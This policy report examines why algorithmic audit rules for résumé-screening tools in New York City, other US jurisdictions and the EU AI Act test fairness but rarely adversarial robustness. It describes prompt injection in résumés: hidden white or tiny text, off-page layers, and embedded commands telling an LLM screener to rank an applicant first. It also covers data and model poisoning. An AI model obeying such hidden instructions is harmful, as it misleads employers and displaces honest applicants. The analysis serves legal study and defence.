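# Why algorithmic audit regimes measure fairness but rarely adversarial robustness

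## Fairness metrics, adversarial robustness and what an audit is

Many employers use software to read job applications before any person does. A résumé screening tool extracts the text from an applicant's file, compares it with the job description and returns a score or a decision to advance or reject the applicant. Some tools match keywords, while others pass the text to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Several governments now require or encourage checks, usually called algorithmic audits, on tools like these.

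Fairness between groups concerns whether a hiring tool advances men and women, or applicants of different races, at similar rates. Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps giving correct outputs when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. For example, an applicant might try to trick the tool by adding a list of skills in white letters on a white page, which the software reads but a recruiter never sees. Knowing how fair a tool is helps very little in judging how robust it is, and vice versa.

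### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for the same role, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 and the men's is 1. For tools that only give scores, New York City's hiring law replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

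Whether 0.8 is a bad result depends on the four-fifths rule, a convention in the US government's 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the codified text (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024), enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower rate that disadvantages a group. A ratio of exactly 0.8 therefore just passes, but with 39 women instead of 40, the ratio would be 0.78 and would fall below the threshold.

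Under the guidelines, a gap that breaches the rule may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. The difference between 39 out of 100 and 50 out of 100, for example, is not significant at the usual 5% level. The guidelines also allow a gap within the rule to count if it matters in both statistical and practical terms. If a thousand men and a thousand women applied, and 500 and 450 advanced, the ratio would be 0.9, which satisfies the rule, yet chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in forty. Gerchick and colleagues note that the EEOC itself has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

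The legal idea behind the figures is disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, whatever the employer intended. An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact can generally still defend it by showing validity, the degree to which the procedure measures or predicts what the job requires. The employer might show that scores correlate with later performance, or that a test's content is representative of the work. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the same question applies to any screening device under civil rights law: "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

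An easily tricked tool ought to do badly on that question. But under the guidelines, the question normally comes up only after a disparity appears. If the hiring process as a whole shows no adverse impact, the agencies usually do not expect the employer to validate its individual parts.

The EEOC may rescind the guidelines. *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Seyfarth, lists the rescission among the agency's plans as of July 2026, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The guidelines stay in effect until the agency completes the process. Disparate impact liability would remain even without them, because it is part of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a statute the agency cannot repeal.

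Trickery changes these figures only if it changes how many men or women are selected. Suppose that five of the 50 men and four of the 40 women in the earlier example got through by using hidden text, each displacing an honest applicant of the same sex. The selection rates are still 0.5 and 0.4 and the ratio is still 0.8, even though nine of the ninety places have gone to people the tool would otherwise have rejected. If only the men had cheated, and had displaced women, the ratio would have fallen, but an auditor could not tell why from the ratio alone.

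### Robustness to accident and to attack

Engineers use "robustness" for two properties. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, describe non-adversarial robustness as a model's ability to keep performing despite noise or a shift between its training data and the data it receives in use. One of their examples is a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine, so that the images no longer look like those in the training set. For a résumé tool, the equivalent unintended problems would be typing errors, a two-column layout that scrambles the extracted text, or a gradual shift in job titles away from those that were common when the developer trained the model.

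Adversarial robustness concerns inputs that someone has deliberately modified to change a system's output, often in ways a human overseer would not notice. A system that handles accidental errors well may still be vulnerable to these changes, and can even be more vulnerable because of it. For example, a text extractor that recovers every word from a badly formatted file will also recover white text hidden on a white background.

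The vocabulary in legislation can be misleading. Nolte and colleagues interpret the EU AI Act as using "robustness" to mean resilience to unintended errors and "cybersecurity" to cover resilience to deliberate manipulation.

Testing a tool against attackers requires what security researchers call a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attackers' goals by their target, which may be the availability of the system, the integrity of its outputs or the privacy of its data and model. Attackers' knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know everything about the system, including its architecture and training data, to black-box, where they know little or nothing about its inner workings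 and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs.

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat model for resume screening tools. The attack is a form of prompt injection, which means placing text in a document to influence the language model that reads it. The attacker is an applicant who wants a better screening result without human readers noticing the manipulation. This applicant knows that employers commonly screen by machine, but does not know the particular system's design or instructions and cannot query it. The applicant has complete control over the PDF, however, and can hide text by matching it to the background colour, shrinking it to one point, placing it outside the visible page or behind another element, or putting it in a layer that text extractors read but screens do not display.

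An attacker who gets one blind attempt is fairly weak, and probably realistic. Someone who could submit fifty versions of a résumé to the same tool and watch the scores would be much stronger, and might well defeat a tool that had withstood the weaker attacker.

The natural figure to report from such a test is the attack success rate, the share of attempted manipulations that change the system's output as intended. If a tester adds a hidden list of skills to 200 résumés that the tool rejected, resubmits them, and 30 advance, the attack success rate is 15%. But language models can give different answers to the same input, so the tester should also resubmit the 200 résumés unchanged. If 10 of the unchanged résumés advance, the hidden text explains only about 20 of the 30.

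The attack success rate also depends on what other applicants do. *ResumeShield* (2026), a paper on defending screening tools, summarises experiments in which injected self-promotion raised an applicant's ranking when candidates were of similar quality and few of them used it, but the advantage collapsed once the practice was widespread. An attack success rate therefore describes a particular combination of tool, threat model and applicant pool. There is little official guidance on how to report one. The glossary that Vassilev and colleagues compiled for NIST defines prompt injection but has no entry for attack success rate, so anyone who publishes one has to explain what they counted.

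### Who acts strategically, and how

A strategic input is any information that a person alters to get a better decision, whether or not the alteration is dishonest. In job applications, the mildest examples are fixing the spelling and moving the relevant job to the top. Some applicants go further and copy phrases from the advertisement, list even programs they have barely used, round eight months up to a year or invent a certificate. Hidden text is the most extreme form. It includes skills lists in white letters and, beyond those, hidden commands that tell the model to rank the candidate first. Inputs toward this extreme tend to be less honest and less visible, but applicants can also lie in visible text or hide skills that they really have.

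Zhang and colleagues examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting software company that has since built their detectors into its products, and found hidden injections in about 1%. More than 90% of those injections contained no explicit instruction to the model, only extra material such as skill names, so the typical hidden injection is closer to keyword padding than to hacking. They did not count visible exaggeration, which is presumably much more common.

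There is no obvious point on the scale where adaptation becomes attack. This matters a lot for judging the applicant but may matter less for judging the tool. If pasting one phrase from the advertisement moves a candidate up forty places, the score depends on phrasing, which is a validity problem even when the applicant has done nothing wrong.

Adversarial robustness in hiring is mainly about interference from two groups, the applicants the tool assesses and outside attackers. An attacker who doesn't want a job might flood the tool with junk so that real applications go unread, tamper with the data a vendor uses to train its model, or try to extract other people's personal details. Applicants have easier access because the employer asks them to submit a file.

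The company under audit can also act strategically. Gerchick and colleagues cite worries about "audit washing", where an audit gives a system credibility it has not earned, and "discrimination-hacking", where auditors select the data or models that produce the most presentable figures. These problems affect whether any audit should be believed, rather than how easily a tool can be tricked. A robustness audit would be no safer from them than a fairness audit, because a vendor free to choose the attacks could choose weak ones.

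### Audits, assessments and security tests

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define auditing as the systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria fixed in advance. The purposes they list include testing for compliance with regulations and uncovering vulnerabilities. The auditor may be an employee, an outsider hired by the company, or someone the company did not hire, such as a regulator or a journalist. This definition is wide enough to cover both questions about the résumé tool. The checks that laws prescribe are narrower, and what they require of the auditor varies widely.

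New York City's bias audit uses a fixed measure. The auditor obtains counts of applicants by sex and race and computes the rates and impact ratios, and the employer publishes a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio. An auditor with good records of past decisions can do the calculations without running the tool being audited.

An assessment of process looks instead at what an organisation has done about risk. According to Cen and Alur, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal institutions to complete a questionnaire with 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation before they put a system into use. The directive also requires testing, but the questionnaire describes the system and its safeguards. An organisation can describe its safeguards against manipulation without anyone having tried to get past them.

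In a security test, the tester tries to make the system fail. One common form is red teaming, which NIST describes as a structured effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in a system. The tester must at least be able to submit inputs they choose and see the outputs. Cen and Alur call this black-box access and argue that every auditor should have it as a minimum, whatever the audit is for. The test produces a list of weaknesses, or an attack success rate under a stated threat model.

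The name of a check does not reliably show what type of check it is. California's privacy law provides for an annual "cybersecurity audit" of businesses whose handling of personal data poses a significant risk, and that audit covers the security of the data processing. A company with flawless encryption could still use a résumé screener that any applicant can fool.

An audit regime is a set of rules that requires or encourages checks on an automated system, along with those who carry out the checks and enforce the rules. The claim that such regimes measure fairness but rarely adversarial robustness could be wrong if laws explicitly require protection against attack, as the EU AI Act appears to, or if auditors test for manipulation even though no rule tells them to. The claim could also be true but unimportant, if manipulation is so rare or ineffective that leaving it out of audits does little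 harm.

Each possibility calls for different evidence. Legal texts show what regimes require, while published audits and interviews with auditors show what auditors do with those requirements. Field data and controlled experiments provide evidence on how often applicants manipulate screening tools and how well it works. Mathematical theory helps answer whether an impact ratio still means the same thing once applicants adapt to the tool.

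## What United States hiring rules require to be tested

No federal statute in the United States requires employers to test their hiring software on a schedule. The most detailed testing requirement is in the New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) unless an independent auditor has completed a bias audit of it within the past year. An AEDT is software that substantially assists or replaces a human decision on hiring or promotion. Federal law works mostly after the fact, through complaints and lawsuits, and most of the newer state rules are closer to the federal approach than to New York City's.

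### New York City's bias audit

The statute defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that "shall include but not be limited to" testing the tool for disparate impact by sex, race and ethnicity. An auditor could read "not be limited to" as permission to test other things, although the name "bias audit" suggests that any additional tests should relate to bias.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, then defined the required testing as a set of calculations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). For a tool that selects or classifies people, the auditor must "at a minimum" calculate each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, so Black women, for instance, are counted as a separate group. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor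 replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, which is the share of each group that scores above the median.

In the first of DCWP's two worked examples, a résumé screener advanced 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, which gives the women an impact ratio of 0.979. The table that combines sex and race shows that seven of 17 Native American women advanced. Their ratio is 0.789, just under four-fifths, and one more woman advancing would have raised it to about 0.90. Auditors may leave out groups like this one that make up less than 2% of the data, if they report the groups' numbers and justify the omission.

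The second example is a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The impact ratio is 0.58 for White applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. Local Law 144 would let an employer publish those figures and keep using the tool. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the agency's list of frequently asked questions, states that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Other discrimination laws still apply, and a published ratio of 0.33 would help anyone suing under them. But the auditor doesn't have to check whether the score measures culture fit, or whether culture fit matters for the job.

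Because the scoring rate compares people with the median, it also can't detect anything that moves all the scores together. If every applicant padded their résumé and gained ten points, the median would rise by ten points and all the rates would stay the same. The rate also doesn't reflect how far above the median anyone is. Suppose that equal numbers of men and women apply, that half the men score 90 and the other half 10, and that half the women score 55 and the other half 45. Half of each group is above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1, yet an employer who interviews everyone above 80 will interview only men. In January 2023, Holistic AI, a company that audits such tools, warned the agency that scores in two clusters could make the metric misleading, but the final rule still uses the median. The company's comments are listed on the official page for the rule, DCWP's *Automated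 Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

The data requirements matter more for adversarial robustness than the choice of metric. An audit must normally use historical data, meaning records from employers' real use of the tool. Employers can pool their records, even if they used the tool to fill quite different jobs. Auditors may not infer applicants' race or sex to fill gaps in the data. An employer may rely on test data, which the rules define as any data that isn't historical, only when there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit. DCWP has set no specific requirement for statistical significance.

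To find out whether white text fools a résumé screener, an auditor would have to make up résumés and submit them, and those résumés would be test data. In one of DCWP's examples, an employer with three years of adequate records "may not rely on a bias audit conducted using test data". The auditor can still run such tests in addition to the required calculations, but they don't count toward the employer's legal compliance. The historical records will include any tricks applicants have already tried, but those tricks won't be labeled.

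When an employer qualifies to use test data, the agency requires only an explanation of where the data came from. An audit would satisfy the rules whether the auditor included manipulated résumés in the sample or used only clean, well-formatted ones.

The law does not cover some of the tools that are easiest to manipulate. An AEDT has to produce a "simplified output" such as a score, tag or ranking, and DCWP's definition of that term excludes the output of tools that merely translate or transcribe text, such as those that "convert a resume from a PDF". Hidden text gets in during that conversion. If the converter is part of a larger scoring tool, the audit will pick up its effects on the final selection rates, but no one has to examine the conversion itself. The rules also cover only software in which a computer at least partly identifies the inputs or their weights. A filter that looks for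 ten keywords typed in by a recruiter would probably not count, though it is one of the easiest screening tools to trick. Searching a database of résumés for people who haven't applied is also exempt.

Neither the law nor the rules mention applicants who manipulate their inputs. The statute does name firewalls and antivirus software, but only as examples of tools that are not AEDTs.

One provision may even help applicants who want to manipulate the tool a little. At least ten business days before using it, the employer must tell candidates which "job qualifications and characteristics" it will assess. Applicants have good reasons to want this information, and the notice can be quite general, but it still narrows down what to put in the white text. An auditor with a realistic threat model would therefore assume that a New York applicant has read the notice and give the simulated attacker the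 same information.

The auditor must have had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool and must have no financial interest in the employer or vendor. The agency keeps no list of approved auditors and requires no particular qualification, so an auditor who can divide one percentage by another doesn't also need to know how to attack a language model. Employers can be penalized only for skipping the audit, the published summary or the notices. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

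These duties had not changed by July 2026, when the official page still showed the rule that took effect on 5 July 2023. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which lists the rules the agency plans to make between July 2026 and June 2027, includes no change to the AEDT rules. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) only requires a study of how AEDTs affect the city's own employees and hiring.

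Enforcement may still become stricter. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller called the agency's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, WilmerHale expects more aggressive investigations under a new commissioner and advises companies to inventory their AEDTs. More enforcement of the current rules would produce more bias audits without changing what they test.

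### Title VII and the order of proof

Federal law reaches hiring software mainly through Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general aptitude tests. These requirements excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate than white applicants, and the company had not shown that the requirements had much to do with the jobs. The court held the requirements unlawful even without proof of discriminatory intent. Congress wrote a version of this rule into Title VII in 1991.

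A disparate impact case now proceeds in a fixed order. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", and evidence of validity is used at this step. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by identifying an alternative practice that would serve the employer's needs with less impact and that the employer refuses to adopt. An employer who can show at the outset that the practice doesn't cause the disparity "shall not be required to demonstrate" business necessity.

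The Uniform Guidelines follow the same order. The EEOC issued them jointly with the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice in *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (1978). The full text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (2016), encourages all employers to use valid procedures but does not require validity studies "where no adverse impact results".

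In other respects the Guidelines resemble New York City's audit, but employers can do the checking themselves and do not have to publish the results. They keep records of their own applicants and should check for adverse impact at least once a year, for each group that makes up at least 2% of the local labour force or the relevant workforce. The four-fifths rule serves as a rough pass mark.

The rules come closest to mentioning cheating in a section on letting applicants retake a test, which permits employers to take "reasonable steps to preserve the security" of their procedures. In 1978 this presumably meant keeping the questions and the answer key from circulating. The section doesn't require anyone to check whether these steps work.

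The agencies generally leave individual parts of a hiring process alone when the whole shows no adverse impact. According to the EEOC text, they may still examine a single part if, for example, courts have already found that kind of procedure unrelated to similar jobs, as with some height and weight requirements. The Supreme Court took a stricter view in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Black candidates for promotion had passed a written test at about 68% of the white candidates' rate, but the employer then promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of white candidates. The court held that the final figures did not excuse the test. An applicant can therefore challenge a résumé screener even if later interviews offset its effect, but must first show that the screener passes groups at different rates.

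### Whether an easily tricked tool could fail on validity

If a case does reach the question of validity, a tool that applicants can easily trick could fail, because its scores would partly reflect who knows the trick. But the usual validation methods could easily miss the problem.

In a criterion-related study, the employer compares people's scores with some measure of how well they do the job. The Guidelines generally accept a relationship that is statistically significant at the 5% level, which is a low bar for detecting manipulation. Suppose honest scores have a correlation of 0.30 with job performance, and manipulation replaces a person's real score with an effectively random one. The correlation is then 0.30 multiplied by the share of people who are honest. If 1% of people cheat, roughly the rate of hidden text that Zhang and colleagues found in résumés, it falls to 0.297, too small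 a change for a study to detect. If 30% cheat, it falls to 0.21, but a study of 200 people needs a correlation of only about 0.14 for significance, so the tool would usually still pass. The Guidelines do call for closer review when a large study produces only a weak correlation, but mainly when the adverse impact is also large.

Employers often run these studies on their current staff, because performance ratings already exist for them. This can hide the problem completely. People who already have the job have much less reason to stuff keywords into a résumé, so the study shows how the tool behaves when nobody is trying to beat it. The Guidelines say that the sample should, as far as feasible, represent the candidates normally available for the job. A plaintiff could argue that a sample without manipulators does not meet that standard when many applicants try to game the tool. The argument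 is reasonable, but it depends on evidence of how common gaming is for that particular tool, which usually only the employer could collect.

Employers can also defend a test by showing that its content represents the job. A test made up of realistic programming tasks is representative of programming work even if the answers are widely available online. This defense is weaker for résumé screeners, because writing a résumé is rarely part of the job.

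An expert witness could easily show the court that a tool can be tricked by submitting the same résumé with and without a hidden list of skills and comparing the scores. If the difference were large, the employer would struggle to explain what the score measures. Manipulation might also matter at the other stages of the case. If one group used the trick more than others, this could itself produce the disparity the plaintiff needs, and a version of the tool that ignores hidden text would be an obvious alternative practice to propose. The law therefore leaves room for evidence about robustness, but only if somebody sues, shows a disparity and thinks of running the experiment. An employer whose tool is equally easy for everyone to trick may never have to answer such evidence.

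### The EEOC's AI guidance and the retreat from disparate impact

The EEOC published two documents applying these principles to AI. In the first, a May 2022 document on the Americans with Disabilities Act, the agency warned that software could reject people who were able to do the job, even if the software had been validated on applicants in general. For example, a memory game might measure memory well for most people but give a meaningless score to someone who has trouble seeing the screen. This is close to a robustness requirement, but a non-adversarial one, because the applicant who produces the unusual input is trying to be assessed accurately.

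The second document, from May 2023, was the EEOC's most direct treatment of hiring algorithms and covered adverse impact under Title VII. It treated algorithmic tools as selection procedures under the Guidelines, explained how to apply the four-fifths rule to them, and warned employers that they could be liable for a tool built by a vendor. It also encouraged employers to keep checking their tools for disparities. It expressly left out the later stages of the analysis, including whether a tool validly measures traits that matter for the job. An employer using an easily tricked tool might have got into trouble at those stages.

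The EEOC removed both documents from its website in early 2025, after the change of administration. They only explained the commission's view of existing law, so their removal did not change anyone's obligations, but it left employers with less guidance. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. A Justice Department opinion followed on 9 June 2026, and the proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines had reached the White House by October.

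An executive order or a Justice Department opinion can set federal agencies' priorities, but Title VII remains in force, and applicants can still sue under it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a rejected applicant could pursue disparate impact claims against Workday, whose software screens applications for many employers. If the Guidelines are withdrawn, courts will still have to decide what counts as disparate impact and as job-related, drawing on *Griggs*, *Teal* and later cases. Employers would lose the most detailed official description of an acceptable validity study.

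That loss also matters for robustness. The Guidelines never required anyone to test a tool against manipulation, but they are the main federal text under which employers have to produce evidence that a tool's scores are valid. Without them, an employer might find it harder to know in advance what evidence a court will accept, and a plaintiff would have one less standard for judging a study that excluded people who manipulated the tool.

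New York City's bias audit would survive the rescission because DCWP's own rules spell out the formulas, although it cites the Guidelines as the model for them. The city's definition of the groups to compare is more vulnerable because it refers to the categories in the EEO-1, a federal workforce report. The law firm Seyfarth's bulletin on the EEOC's plans describes reporting requirements as another target. If the EEOC abolished or rewrote the EEO-1, the city might have to amend its definition before auditors could be sure which groups to count.

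New York State has moved in the opposite direction. Paul, Weiss' *New York State and City Employment Law Update* (2026) describes an amendment that writes disparate impact claims into the state's human rights law, which courts had recognised even though the law did not expressly provide for them. The employer's defence is again that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* adds that the defence fails if a less discriminatory practice could meet the same need. An employer who publishes a poor impact ratio under the city's law could therefore have to prove under state law that the practice is valid.

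### California, Illinois and Colorado

California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's employment discrimination regulations, extended them to automated decision systems effective 1 October 2025. The regulations do not require employers to test anything, but evidence of "anti-bias testing or similar proactive efforts", or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim. A court can consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. The regulations do not prescribe a metric, auditor or pass mark, and they do not mention manipulated inputs.

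California's approach has an advantage over New York City's because an employer gains more from a thorough test than from a perfunctory one. But the incentive is to look for bias. A company that spent its budget testing whether applicants could fool its screener would have little evidence to offer a court hearing a discrimination claim, unless the method worked better for some groups than others. *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (PYMNTS, July 2026) describes increasingly complex compliance duties for employers who screen candidates with AI.

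Illinois requires even less testing. Since 1 January 2026, amendments to the state's Human Rights Act have required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibited them from using it in a discriminatory way (Nelson Mullins, 2026). An employer would need to calculate something like selection rates to know whether it was complying, but the amendments do not require this or any other test, and they do not address robustness.

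Colorado's AI law is the only one of these rules whose text refers to attacks. The legislature passed it in 2024 and later postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 to leave time for revisions. As passed, it covered "high-risk" systems, including those that play a substantial part in hiring decisions, and required both developers and the companies using them to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". Companies using such a system had to complete an impact assessment every year, either themselves or through a contractor. It had to describe the data the system processes, the risks of discrimination, and whatever metrics the company used to evaluate performance and known limitations, but the law set no minimum score on those metrics.

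The 2024 text also offered a defence to companies that discovered and corrected a violation through "adversarial testing or red teaming", provided that they otherwise followed a recognised risk management framework such as NIST's. Because the law was about discrimination, a red team that got a hiring tool to treat older applicants worse would have found a violation, but one that got it to advance anyone with the right white text would not have, unless the trick also disadvantaged a protected group.

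## What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires hiring tools to withstand people who try to manipulate them, which no United States hiring rule does. The Act's strictest duties short of a ban apply to high-risk AI systems, which include software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Most of these duties apply to the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. An employer who uses the system is a deployer and has lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions.

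A provider can avoid the high-risk category by documenting why its system poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. One example in the Act's recitals, which explain its aims but are not binding, is turning unstructured data into structured data. A stand-alone program that converts résumés from PDFs might therefore be exempt, much as it is in New York City. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, which a tool that scores applicants almost certainly does.

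### Accuracy, errors and attacks in Article 15

*Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It sets no numerical threshold for any of the three. Its second paragraph requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which might eventually make "appropriate" more precise.

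Under the third paragraph, providers must declare the system's accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Nolte and colleagues point out that this leaves the choice of metric to the provider. The choice also affects measured robustness, because engineers often calculate it as the drop in accuracy between clean and altered inputs.

Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 are qualified, and advances 100 people, 80 of them qualified. It has judged 960 applicants correctly, so its overall accuracy is 96%. If 20 unqualified applicants use hidden text to take the places of 20 qualified ones, overall accuracy falls only to 92%, but the share of advanced applicants who are qualified falls from 80% to 60%. A provider could therefore make the tool look more robust by reporting the four-point drop in accuracy instead of the 20-point drop in that share. Nolte and colleagues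 call for research on such selective reporting, which they term "robustness hacking".

The fourth paragraph, on robustness, requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those arising from its interaction with people or other systems. The provider must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backups and fail-safe plans. For example, a résumé tool might pass any file it can't read cleanly to a recruiter instead of giving it a low score.

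Providers of systems that keep learning after release must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. If a résumé tool favours men and is retrained on the people it helped to hire, the next version will learn from a group with too many men. Hidden text in résumés could cause a similar problem if the tool learned from applicants who had used it to reach the interview, but the provision mentions only "possibly biased outputs". Nolte and colleagues add that systems that do not learn after release can also suffer from feedback loops, which their providers may have to address under the general duty of accuracy.

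The fifth paragraph deals with attackers. High-risk systems must be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must have technical measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, perhaps by sending in thousands of fake applications that the vendor later trains on
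- model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a pre-trained component, such as a language model that the vendor downloads
- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs designed to make the model err, such as a résumé with hidden text
- confidentiality attacks, such as getting the tool to reveal other applicants' details
- model flaws, a term that Nolte and colleagues find vague because machine learning research has no established counterpart for it.

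Nolte and colleagues note that a high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks. They suggest that legislators required less resilience to attacks because a provider has less control over attackers than over its own errors. In both cases, the provider may take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, and may accept some remaining risk.

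They also interpret the fifth paragraph as requiring providers to assess each component separately. The provider of a résumé tool would then have to examine both the PDF converter and the language model that processes its output.

### Bias without a prescribed metric

Article 10 governs the data that providers use to train, validate and test a system. According to the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, providers must examine the data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025) quotes a further requirement that the data be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

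The Act prescribes no fairness metric or threshold, such as a selection rate, an impact ratio or the four-fifths rule. Its duty to look for bias applies more to the data than to the tool's decisions. A provider could establish that women wrote half of the training résumés and that the labels don't favour men, yet never calculate what share of women the finished tool advances. The technical documentation should also report accuracy for each group on which the provider intends the system to be used, but a tool can be equally accurate for men and women and still advance them at very different rates. EU discrimination law still applies to the employer, whatever the provider has measured.

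The AI Act therefore partly reverses the usual contrast between fairness and robustness. It lists particular attacks but does not specify how to measure fairness, whereas New York City's rules give a fairness formula and do not mention manipulation. The reversal is only partial because the Act has no robustness metric either. It sets no maximum attack success rate and does not specify what a tester should assume an attacker knows or how many attempts the tester should make.

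Checking for bias can require information that data protection law restricts, such as applicants' ethnicity or disabilities. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, moved the permission to use such data into a new Article 4a and extended it to employers and providers of other AI systems. They may use the data only when strictly necessary, and a provider of a high-risk system must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be good enough. New York City's rules, by contrast, give priority to real records. Testing a résumé tool for manipulation raises fewer of these problems, because made-up résumés are usually enough.

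### Whether a doctored résumé counts as an attack

Suppose a job applicant adds hidden text to a résumé and uploads it through the employer's website. The applicant is a third party in the ordinary sense, because they are neither the provider nor the employer, but it is less clear whether they are "unauthorised".

On a narrow reading, authorisation is about access, so an unauthorised third party is someone who breaks into the system. An applicant whom the employer invited to submit a file would not be covered, whatever the file contains. Recital 76 gives this reading some support. The draft European cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), takes its definition of cybersecurity from that recital, and the definition refers to "malicious third parties". That term may not fit most people who doctor a résumé, because they want an interview and do not mean to harm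 the system.

On a broader reading, an applicant counts as unauthorised if the employer has not allowed the alteration. The employer has allowed the applicant to submit a résumé, but not to secretly change the ranking. This reading fits better with the rest of the paragraph, which covers inputs designed to make a model err. People who are allowed to submit inputs are best placed to submit such ones, so if an invitation to apply took someone outside the paragraph, the reference to adversarial examples would cover hardly anyone who might try to fool a résumé tool. Recital 76, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, also treats adversarial attacks as a form of cyberattack. An employer could strengthen the case by adding a ban on hidden text to its application terms.

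The doctored résumé might instead fall under the fourth paragraph, which mentions inconsistencies that arise from interaction with "natural persons". The words on the page don't match the words in the file, which is an inconsistency in the everyday sense. Nolte and colleagues would presumably disagree, since they read the fourth paragraph as covering unintentional causes and the fifth as covering deliberate acts.

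However, they do not think the line is clean. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 counts both accidental and deliberate causes as cyber threats, and they argue that the AI Act splits this concept artificially. They trace the split to the Commission's first draft of the AI Act, which moved resilience to attack from robustness to cybersecurity. The 2019 ethics guidelines on which the Act builds had treated it as part of robustness. Recital 27 still describes resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance as "technical robustness".

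Nolte and colleagues do not discuss job applicants. If their distinction is combined with the narrow reading of "unauthorised", neither the fourth nor the fifth paragraph covers the doctored résumé. It is too deliberate for the fourth, and it falls outside the fifth because the employer invited it. The legislators seem unlikely to have wanted this, and the broader reading seems more persuasive. No court has settled the question, and the duty does not yet apply to anyone. Even if neither paragraph covers the résumé, a tool that ranks people by invisible text would still have trouble meeting the general duty of accuracy.

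Which paragraph applies may affect whether a provider has to take organisational measures, such as having a recruiter compare the extracted text with the visible page. The fourth paragraph explicitly requires such measures, but the fifth refers only to technical solutions, and it is uncertain whether it requires organisational ones too.

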